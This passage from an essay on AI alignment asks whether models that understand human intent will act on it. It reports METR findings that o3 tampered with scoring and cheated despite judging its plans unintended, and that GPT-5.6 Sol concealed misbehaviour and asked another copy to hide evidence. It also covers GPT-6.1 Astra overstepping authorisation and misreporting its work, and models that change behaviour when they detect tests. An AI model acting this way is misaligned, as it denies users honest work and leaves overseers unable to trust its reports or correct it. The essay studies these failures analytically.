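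This explains much of the disagreement, but Barnett had a good answer to it. MIRI had advised engineers to start with a machine that performs a limited task, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, rather than one that would run the world according to people's idealised values. According to an Arbital page on such machines, even an adequate description of the task would be difficult to convey. But for a limited task, the designer needs little more than the ordinary meaning of "without killing the patients", which GPT-4 understands.

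Yudkowsky eventually conceded that it was a small piece of good news that language models might end up at the centre of AI, because sentences that people can read might then play an essential part in a machine's thinking. He thought this was outweighed by the much worse news that deep learning had produced these systems and nobody could see how they worked. Someone else on MIRI's side admitted that neither they nor Yudkowsky had expected machines to handle language so well so early. Critics also cited an old remark, which Yudkowsky had praised, that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". The remark looks wrong as a prediction about the order of events. Yudkowsky's defenders accepted that it might be, but denied that he had ever regarded language as a major part of the alignment problem.

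Barnett seems to be right that MIRI once presented writing down the goal as a serious difficulty in its own right, and that this difficulty has shrunk, but as Yudkowsky says, it was never the only one. The change matters a good deal to a designer worried about drawn faces, because Hibbard's critics could say in 2006 that nobody knew how to get a machine to reject such faces before it became powerful. A machine that is not superintelligent can now reject them and explain why.

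### How far does the agreement go?

Barnett's evidence came from GPT-4's answers in conversation, and he gave no figure for how often they match people's. People tend to write down dilemmas that they have met or can easily imagine, so a test built from those dilemmas mostly measures agreement on familiar cases. A model could do very well on such a test, and its answers could still differ from people's on a case as new as Terri Schiavo's would have been to the Greek labellers.

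A model that has the designer's concept of happiness should judge the drug the same way whether she calls it "a treatment for unhappiness" or "a drip that keeps people docile". If the model's verdict changes with the description, a machine could get a favorable verdict by choosing its words, as it could under Loosemore's rule about asking permission.

Some of the most useful evidence about unusual cases comes from outside ethics, where researchers have asked a model whether it did what the user wanted. Programming tasks work well for this because the user's intention is often fairly clear and the model has found a way around it that the user had not foreseen.

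### Cheating that the model recognises

An AI system is "reward hacking" when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how people measure success, without doing the job they wanted. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, which tests advanced AI systems, describes several models that did this on programming and research tasks. For example, they tampered with the scoring or found the answers the scorer was using. The report concentrates on OpenAI's o3 model.

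Older examples of the same behaviour could be explained by ignorance. An agent that learned to exploit the scoring in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners did not know what the objects on the screen represented or how people meant the game to be played, and the agent that ran past the coin was in much the same position. Modern language models do know such things. They can explain why cheating is undesirable, and they say they would never do it.

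The researchers showed o3 one of its own plans for cheating and asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" every time, so it classified the plan as its users would but had broken the rules anyway. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably said that its conduct was what the user intended, although the researchers counted it as cheating.

The mixed result makes the ten noes more convincing, because it suggests that o3 was not just saying no whenever anybody questioned its behaviour. The same model also showed both failures. When it said no, it had the right classification but didn't act on it, and when it said yes, it seems to have understood what the user wanted differently from the researchers.

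Asking o3 afterwards, though, shows only that it could judge the plan correctly once somebody raised the question, not that it made this judgement while planning. A person who speeds down an empty road may later admit that it was illegal without having thought about the law at the time. To examine the earlier stage, METR worked with OpenAI to search 2,752 past queries for signs of cheating in o3's private reasoning, the notes it writes before answering. The reasoning they examined closely resembled what o3 said openly in its answers, so it was evidently cheating on purpose in the sense of following a plan. It is harder to tell whether o3 had also considered that the user would object.

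The researchers tested whether o3 had simply mistaken the tasks for a game in which finding a loophole is part of the challenge. They added different instructions to one task and ran o3 twenty times with each. Telling it to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When they presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, it planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. (With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.) The researchers admit that o3 could probably tell the story was contrived, so it might behave differently if it believed something important was at stake.

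The frequency of cheating varied widely between tasks. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs over one large collection of tasks. In another set it cheated in about 30% of runs, and on one task in that set it cheated every time. The researchers suggest that the rate may have been higher in the second set because the model could read the whole scoring program, which made flaws easier to find and may have prompted it to consider cheating. o3 usually did the job and cheated mostly where cheating was easy to think of, so it would be wrong to say that it didn't care what users wanted.

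People who took the same tests had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. They had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and on rare occasions used them. The comparison is therefore rough, but it suggests that knowing what the user wants restrains people more than it restrained o3.

According to the researchers, reinforcement learning strengthens cheating when flawed scoring rewards it. Developers also train their models to respect people's intentions, but much of that training takes place in conversations, and the tests were probably more like the exercises in which models learn to get high scores. If so, o3 had learned to respect intentions in one kind of situation and to cheat in another, and it cheated on the tests because they resembled the exercises. This explanation doesn't require o3 to have a secret goal of its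 own. The researchers thought that training models to behave well in a wider variety of situations might be enough to stop the cheating.

An obvious remedy, very close to Barnett's value function, is to ask one model whether another has cheated and punish the second whenever the answer is yes. METR warns against relying on this. A model trained this way learns to avoid whatever the judge detects, so it may stop cheating or may cheat more subtly. METR cites experiments in which strong training pressure led to subtler cheating. It suggests using the judge to find flaws in the scoring and then fixing them, so that cheating no longer raises the score. This makes use of the judge's classifications without training a model to evade them.

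### GPT-5.6 Sol

A year later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run with the same software. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. It found that the estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated.

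| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tests can measure |

METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement, but they show how much can depend on a classification. The runs are the same in every row, yet someone who cared only about the score would call the model far more capable than someone who cared about how it got the score. Training is based only on the score unless its designers have found a way to account for how the model got it.

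The post doesn't say whether GPT-5.6 Sol recognised its own cheating as unintended, so this case can't simply be added to the evidence about o3. It says that the model concealed misbehaviour and, in at least one of the incidents OpenAI reported, tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. Concealment suggests that the model expected people to object, but doesn't prove it, since a model might learn to leave things out merely because incomplete reports scored better in training.

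The testers think that the rate of cheating also depends on the exact wording of the instructions, so it isn't a fixed property of the model. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to review the post before publication, although the testers say this didn't change any of their conclusions.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and after

In September 2026, OpenAI gave up its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra for a related reason. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and sometimes reported its actions inaccurately. OpenAI described it as more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, the company's head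 of safety systems, said that it fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work.

Although worse in some respects, the model had become better at finishing complicated tasks and less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the job is done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Jain said that it remains difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An engineer who rewards persistence may well get a model that sometimes oversteps its permissions, because a system trying to finish a job can treat an access restriction like a technical fault.

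These reports therefore don't establish which of the two failures occurred. It is often unclear what a user has authorised. A person who asks an assistant to book a flight has presumably authorised it to visit the airline's website, and presumably not to borrow a colleague's password, but many possible actions are less clear than either of these. GPT-6.1 Astra may have classified more actions as authorised than its users would, or it may have correctly predicted which actions they would consider unauthorised and taken them anyway. Its inaccurate reports make the second explanation more plausible but don't settle the question. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause, and the press accounts give no rates to compare with o3's.

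OpenAI released a successor on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says that the company used the delay to strengthen its safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes from the safety document that OpenAI published with the model. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the last version released, but it was more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting" its work. This looks more like a failure to act on people's classification of obstacles than a failure to share it. A model that leaves out an obstacle it knows about probably knows what an obstacle is, although it may have a different idea of what is worth mentioning.

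Unreleased models may be worse. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises an Axios report, based on interviews with more than two dozen people, in which employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said their newest systems were more capable than anything on the market and harder to control in internal tests. This is hearsay, without figures, from people the public can't question. But it agrees with what Jain said about GPT-6.1 Astra, and it is not what one would expect if understanding people better automatically made a machine more obedient.

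### Telling the two failures apart

The designer originally feared that her machine would put drawn faces in the same class as living ones. Evidence from language models suggests she can worry less about this than Yudkowsky's 2008 essays implied, at least for cases that people have talked about or would agree on at a glance. The models learned these boundaries from human writing, long before anyone built a superintelligence. She has much less evidence about cases that would divide people, or that only a powerful search would find.

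Her other assumption was that a machine which shared her classification would act on it, and o3 is a clear counterexample. When a machine misclassifies drawn faces, the designer can correct the boundary by labelling some. That remedy won't help here, because o3 already classified its plan as something the user didn't want, and telling it so in advance made almost no difference. The effect of that classification on its behaviour needed to change, and that effect depends on what its training rewarded.

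This is milder than the theoretical case of a superintelligence that knows what its designers meant but has no reason to do it. The cheating that METR saw in 2025 was easy to spot, did little harm, and came from a model that mostly did as people asked. It shows that a system trained by present methods can know what people want and still not do it. It doesn't show that this gap between knowledge and behaviour will widen as systems improve, though the reports from 2026 give some reason to fear it.

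The designer could find out which failure she is facing by doing what the researchers did with o3. When her machine does something strange, she can ask it whether that was what she wanted. If it says yes, she has a boundary to correct, and if it says no, she has to change what its training rewards. This only works if the machine answers honestly and behaves in her tests as it would elsewhere. OpenAI has acknowledged a problem with the second condition. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), which covers a post the company published in December, reports that more capable models detect signs of an artificial test and adjust their behaviour to what they think the developers expect. The company now combines fixed tests with monitoring of real work and with AI agents that search for misconduct.

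The first condition may be harder to check. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed anything worse. METR's researchers write that they could become more worried if later models misbehave much less, since those models might only have learned not to get caught.

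## How much weight should a designer give to the sense that a classification is obviously wrong?

A designer can test her machine on drawn faces, but she will never test it on most of the cases it might encounter. For those, she has to rely on her sense of what is obviously wrong. Whether she should trust that sense depends partly on how well people can predict what machines will do, and researchers have gathered some evidence about that.

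### Surprises in digital evolution

Researchers in digital evolution run a form of natural selection on a computer. A program copies many candidate designs, changes the copies at random, and keeps those that do best on a score the researcher chose. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked people in the field for stories about results that had surprised them. They received 90 submissions and published 32 stories, which cover the work of more than 50 researchers.

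Karl Sims, for example, wanted simulated creatures that could move over land, so he scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Another team used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program, and tested whether the numbers it returned were in order. The evolved program passed by returning an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. A search for better optical systems found one that beat earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

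Lehman and colleagues explain that experts can find a solution so ridiculous that they never think to penalise it. Yudkowsky described the same blind spot in the biologists, but these experts had written the scoring rule themselves. Discovering one such solution didn't always help them anticipate the next. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves whenever they received the inputs he used in the test. When he made those inputs match the ones in their normal environment, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some of them passed the test by chance.

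These stories can't show how often experts predict badly, because the researchers asked only for surprises and nobody counted the runs that went as expected. Some of the surprises were welcome, since evolution found better solutions than anyone thought possible. The collection is good evidence that experts overlook options, but weak evidence of how often those options are bad. Lehman and colleagues also warn about hindsight bias. Once you have read about the falling towers, it is easy to believe you would have predicted them. A designer who wants to measure her foresight should write down her predictions before she runs the machine.

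### Forecasting a chatbot's choices

Sims's creatures had no information about what he wanted beyond the score. A system that has learned from human writing has more information about what people want, so people might predict its behavior better. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) tested this in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* with 300 people in the United States. The participants first made nine choices with real money at stake, such as how many of their 100 tokens to give to a stranger. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, when asked to decide for a busy human user. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the right answer. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, although the researchers did not tell participants this.

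Here are the results for four of the problems. The last is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does.

| Problem | People's own average choice | Their average forecast | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
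| Tokens bet, out of 200, on a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times as many | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

The researchers scored each average forecast from 0 (matching what people chose) to 1 (matching what GPT-4o chose). For the gift, the forecast was 4.4 tokens from the human average and 17.3 from GPT-4o's, so it scored 4.4 / (4.4 + 17.3), or about 0.20. That was the best of the nine scores, and the worst was 0.08. Even these scores slightly overstate the forecasts' accuracy, because they don't account for errors in direction. On the first bet, people expected the chatbot to be slightly bolder than themselves, but it was much more cautious.

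People's forecasts also followed their own preferences. For every extra token a person gave away, her forecast of the chatbot's gift rose by about a third of a token, and the figure for the other problems ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The same pattern appeared for a 200-token gift that nobody had been asked to make, so people were not simply repeating answers they remembered. Participants who had used AI more were no more accurate. According to *Position* (2024), a critique of claims about artificial general intelligence, people use what they know about themselves to reason about unfamiliar agents, and AI experts tend to do this too.

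He and colleagues later asked 300 new people to predict other participants' choices instead. These people relied on their own tastes about as strongly as the earlier participants had, but their forecasts were much more accurate. They predicted an average gift of 24 tokens and a cooperation rate of 56%, and the actual figures were 20 tokens and 55%. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that one's own brain is a tolerable model of other people's but may be a poor model of something built differently. Nothing in the experiment suggests that people could feel the difference between the two situations.

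Underestimating the gap can be harmful. He and colleagues analyse a model in which a user loses the square of the distance between what she wants and what the machine does. Someone who expects only 15% of the real gap, which is typical of these forecasts, will expect only 0.15², or about 2%, of the real loss. Suppose she would lose 1 by guessing for herself, and finding out more isn't worthwhile. If she would lose 50 by using the machine, she expects to lose 1.1 and sensibly avoids it. If engineers improve it so that she would lose 40, she expects to lose 0.9, so she uses it and loses 40 instead of 1. Improving a machine can therefore do harm if it persuades her to use the machine while it is still worse than guessing.

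The experiment was about tastes in economic games, and GPT-4o had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Newer models may behave more as people expect. He and colleagues accept this, but think people will keep projecting their own tastes, because users with different preferences will still be predicting the same machine's answer.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the related habit of using a language model's answer to one question to judge how it will do on another. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task. People generalised in fairly regular ways, so a small model trained on their judgements could usually predict which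 pairs of questions would change their minds.

The abilities of language models did not follow the same pattern. After seeing Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly answer a question about David Hume's moral philosophy, people became more confident that it could tell which of two acts was clearly wrong, stabbing someone or taking away a son's games because he had skipped school. The model got it wrong. Llama-2 is old and probably a poor guide to what a new model gets wrong. But a designer makes the same kind of inference when she hears her machine discuss happiness sensibly and concludes that it must be able to recognize a happy face.

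Vafa and colleagues also compared how well eight models' answers matched people's expectations. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) for users who would rely on a model once they were 50% sure of it, but lowest (0.379) for users who required 99%. However, the best model for the more cautious users scored only 0.392, and the researchers estimated people's expectations with their small model instead of asking people about every case. It is safer to conclude that GPT-4's greater ability brought no benefit to the most cautious users.

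Other experiments suggest the same. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) report that people judge AI by how difficult tasks are for humans, which distorts their beliefs about how it will perform. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

### How many people agree?

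The designer may also be wrong about how many other people agree. In 1977, Lee Ross and colleagues described the false consensus effect, in which people who make a choice give a higher estimate of how common it is than people who make the opposite choice. Choi and Cha (2019), in *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect*, repeated part of this work with students in the United States and South Korea. American students who expected a female president within a decade thought that 46% of students expected one, while those who did not expect one thought that 22% did.

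Ross and colleagues found a significant effect on 15 of 34 questions. Choi and Cha used the kinds of question that had shown it most strongly, and found it on 10 of 13 among the Americans and 11 of 13 among the Koreans. They also cite an analysis of 155 tests with a moderate average effect, equivalent to a correlation of 0.31. Some of this effect is reasonable, because your own opinion is a sample of one when you know nothing else about a group you belong to. But a designer goes wrong when she treats it as a much larger sample.

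A designer may not learn much by asking her colleagues whether they also find a classification obviously wrong. *Conservative bias, selective political exposure and truly false consensus beliefs*, a study of German attitudes to political asylum, found a stronger false consensus among people who mostly encountered views like their own. An AI company could be that kind of environment, though a survey about asylum can't establish that it is.

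The feeling of certainty has a similar weakness. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* reviews experiments in which people chose between two answers and were more confident the more popular their answer was. Confident people were therefore more likely to be right on questions that most people got right, but less likely to be right on questions that most people got wrong. A strong sense that a drawn face isn't a smile is thus decent evidence that most people would agree, but it is evidence about the machine only if something connects the machine's answers with theirs.

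### What the feeling is worth

Suppose a colleague keeps bringing a designer strange cases, and the designer's machine would accept 10% of them as smiles. The designer looks at the next case and feels sure that the machine will reject it. If she would feel equally sure whether or not the machine accepted the case, her feeling is no evidence about what the machine will do, and the chance that the machine accepts the case is still 10%.

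Now suppose the machine learned from human judgements, so that its mistakes tend to be ones people find understandable. The designer gets the feeling of absurdity in 97% of the cases the machine rejects, but in only 50% of those it accepts. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that the machine accepts a case that feels absurd is

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.97) = 0.050 / 0.923, or about 5.4%.

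So the feeling almost halves the risk. How far it falls depends mainly on how often the designer has the feeling about cases the machine accepts:

| Share of accepted cases that feel absurd to her | Chance that the machine accepts a case that feels absurd |
|---|---|
| 97% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.1% |

This calculation does not depend on how strong the feeling is, so she could be as certain as she has ever been about anything and still be in the first row.

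A designer should give more weight to her doubts than to her certainty. In the 50% example, the machine has a 65% chance of accepting a case that does not feel absurd to her, because the cases it rejects usually do feel absurd to her. If she hesitates over a very realistic sculpture of a face, she should check that case first.

The designer also can't get much more evidence by asking her colleagues. If ten people's reactions were independent, with these same frequencies, and all ten found the case absurd, the risk would fall to about 0.015%. But colleagues find the same things absurd for much the same reasons, so a second opinion adds little and a tenth adds almost nothing.

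### A search through ten thousand cases

So far the colleague has chosen the cases, but a machine that is trying to produce smiles will look for them itself. The designer's confidence about each case doesn't justify equal confidence about all of them together. Suppose the machine considers 10,000 cases that she would find absurd, and has a 0.1% chance of accepting each, independently of the others. It will accept ten on average, and the chance that it accepts none is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%.

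The designer can be right to bet against acceptance in each case and still be wrong to bet that it will never happen, just as someone can bet against each ticket in a lottery that somebody is bound to win. To keep the chance of any acceptance below 1%, she needs a risk per case of about one in a million, so a feeling of obviousness that halves the risk isn't enough.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, though. A machine that rejects one of ten thousand drawings with slightly different grins will probably reject the rest, so the drawings are not ten thousand separate chances for it to go wrong. If the cases fall into 100 kinds, and the machine treats everything of one kind alike, the chance of at least one acceptance is only 9.5%. Nobody knows how many kinds a real search would cover, and a designer can't count them well by imagining them, because she will include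 only the kinds she has thought of.

If even one accepted case scores higher than a real smile, the search will choose it.

### In defence of the designer

The designer does have some good reasons to trust her feeling. If her machine learned from human writing, human judgements shaped both its categories and hers, which is one reason GPT-4 could give Barnett sensible answers to moral questions. The research on confidence also supports her. If her certainty follows what most people would say, and the machine has learned what most people say, her certainty should predict the machine's answer, even on questions that most people get wrong.

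She is also likely to be right that any particular scenario won't happen. For the galaxy to fill up with molecular smiley faces, the machine must count them as smiles, prefer them to everything else it counts as smiles, become able to make them in bulk, and meet nobody who can stop it. If each step had a one-in-three chance, given the steps before it, the whole scenario would have a one-in-81 chance. But Yudkowsky's worry doesn't depend on that exact outcome, and the other outcomes she would hate add to the total probability of a bad one.

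Explaining where her belief came from doesn't refute it either. Suppose Yudkowsky is right that she finds the drawn face absurd only because it ranks low in her preference ordering. Then she would have felt the same whatever the machine was going to do, so the probability that it will accept drawn faces goes back to 10% rather than rising to 90%. The charge of anthropomorphic optimism can remove a reason for confidence, but anyone who thinks the machine probably *will* accept drawn faces still needs an argument about the machine.

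Loosemore called it "a spurious line of attack" to accuse critics of assuming that a machine's intelligence must resemble ours. His complaint has some merit, whatever the problems with his own argument. If a critic calls an outcome absurd, her opponents can say that she is projecting her preferences, and if she gives a technical reason, they can say that she found it afterwards to support a conclusion she already held. If they treat both replies as signs of the same mistake, nothing she says could show that she hasn't made it.

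The charge of anthropomorphic optimism can also apply to the people who make it. A galaxy full of tiny smiley faces comes readily to mind partly because people find it horribly pointless. A pessimist who fears that outcome may also have based his forecast on his own preferences, by picking something he ranks at the bottom instead of the top.

This makes the charge easy to abuse, but it can still be tested. If forecasts come from the forecaster's own preferences, people with different preferences should make different forecasts about the same machine. He and colleagues tested this version of the charge and found that people's forecasts were related to their own choices.

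Testing one designer is harder, but she can ask herself what would change her mind. She might imagine learning that the machine has seen only photographs, and then that it has also read millions of conversations about what makes people happy. If she is equally confident in both cases that it would find the classification obviously wrong, her confidence probably has little to do with the machine. If her confidence rises and she can say why, her opponents should answer her reason. Somebody determined to defend a conclusion could still pass this test by giving the answers a careful person would give.

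### Where people and models part company

A designer's best reason to expect a machine to share her judgement is that it learned from people, but this reason is weakest for the cases she most needs to know about. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that a model trained on human answers may still respond to a new situation in a way no human would. The paper reports that similarity of wording was a better predictor of how models generalised than similarity of meaning as people understand it. For instance, many language models have treated "good" and "bad" as similar because the two words appear in similar sentences.

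*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about what models rely on. Its human participants easily extended a pattern based purely on form. To the extent that language models went beyond their training data, they seemed to do it through similarity of meaning. The two papers can't both be right about every model and task, but both found that models generalise differently from people, which is enough reason for a designer to be cautious about cases unlike any in the model's training data.

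Models' judgements can differ from people's in quite a narrow way. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) examined general statements that people accept despite exceptions, such as "birds fly". The models' judgements depended on how common a property is and how well it identifies the group, roughly as people's do, though less clearly. But the models gave no extra weight to striking properties, whereas people readily agree that "sharks attack swimmers" although hardly any sharks do. Much of the variation in the models' judgements remained unexplained.

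A designer who tested such a model on ordinary statements might find that it repeatedly agreed with her and conclude that it judged generalisations as she did. She would be wrong about cases that involve danger, and she would not feel that anything was wrong, because danger influences her own judgement without her noticing.

### Expecting a genie

A designer who heeds these warnings may make the opposite mistake and expect every machine to behave like a malicious or literal-minded genie. Lehman and colleagues compare digital evolution to stories in which a genie grants the letter of a wish in an unexpected way. The comparison suits their experiments because only the scoring rule guided evolution. A language model has also learned from many requests and from what the people making them turned out to want.

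Present language models are in some ways the opposite of a literal genie, which would apply the form of a rule without regard to its meaning. In the 2026 experiments on linguistic patterns, people did this easily, while models relied on meaning. A user who words every request like a contract to close each loophole is therefore probably guarding against a genie's mistakes rather than a language model's.

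No single personality, kind or ruthless, would have predicted all of GPT-4o's choices in the chatbot experiment, and a pessimistic stereotype would have done badly on most of them. Someone convinced that an AI coldly maximises money would have expected it to give nothing away, never cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and bet every token in both gambles, since each token bet returns 1.05 tokens on average in the first and 1.25 in the second. In fact GPT-4o gave away 49 tokens out of 100, bet only 12 in the first gamble, and bet 123 out of 200 in the second. The participants' naive average forecast was much closer on all three. The pessimist would have beaten it only in the prisoner's dilemma, where GPT-4o cooperated just 10% of the time.

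Natural selection is a better comparison in some respects and a worse one in others. Reinforcement learning can reward a high score on a flawed measure, just as Wade's selection rewarded low numbers of beetles, regardless of how the result was achieved. In one of Lehman and colleagues' stories, an evolving program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the test then gave it and the other broken programs perfect marks. METR found very similar tampering in o3.

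But o3 could also say that its plan was not what the user intended, which no evolved sorting program could do. Someone who thought of o3 in terms of natural selection would have correctly expected it to cheat where the scoring was weak, but might also have wrongly concluded that it had no idea what people wanted, and so never thought to ask it. The comparison helps predict what training rewards, but is much less useful for predicting which concepts a model has learned from human writing.

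### When to trust the feeling

The designer's feeling is good evidence of how the machine will judge a case when the machine learned the concept from people who judge much as she does, when the case resembles ones those people have judged, and when whoever picked the case wasn't looking for something the machine would score highly. Her original machine was trained only on photographs of living faces, so her laugh at the drawn ones was very little evidence of how it would classify them. If she asks a language model about the same drawing, all three conditions hold, and she can be fairly confident of what it will answer. If she then lets a planner search for whatever the language model rates as the happiest possible scene, the third condition fails, and her confidence about drawn faces is hardly any evidence of what the search will produce.

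A designer should trust her sense that a classification is obviously wrong less when people disagree about the case, as they would about someone kept content by a drug, because the machine may have learned from people who disagree with her. Even if she correctly predicts how the machine will classify something, she may still be wrong about what it will do, as o3 demonstrated.

She can also measure how well her sense of absurdity predicts the machine's answers. She might collect 100 strange cases, note which ones feel absurd, and only then look at the machine's answers. Suppose it accepts ten of them, five of which had felt absurd to her. That matches the 50% in the worked example, but with only ten accepted cases the true figure could easily be anywhere from 19% to 81%. If the other numbers stay the same, the chance that the machine accepts the next absurd-seeming case would then be between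 about 2% and 8.5%. More cases would narrow the range, but the result would apply only to cases picked in the same way. If the machine began picking the cases, she would have to start again.
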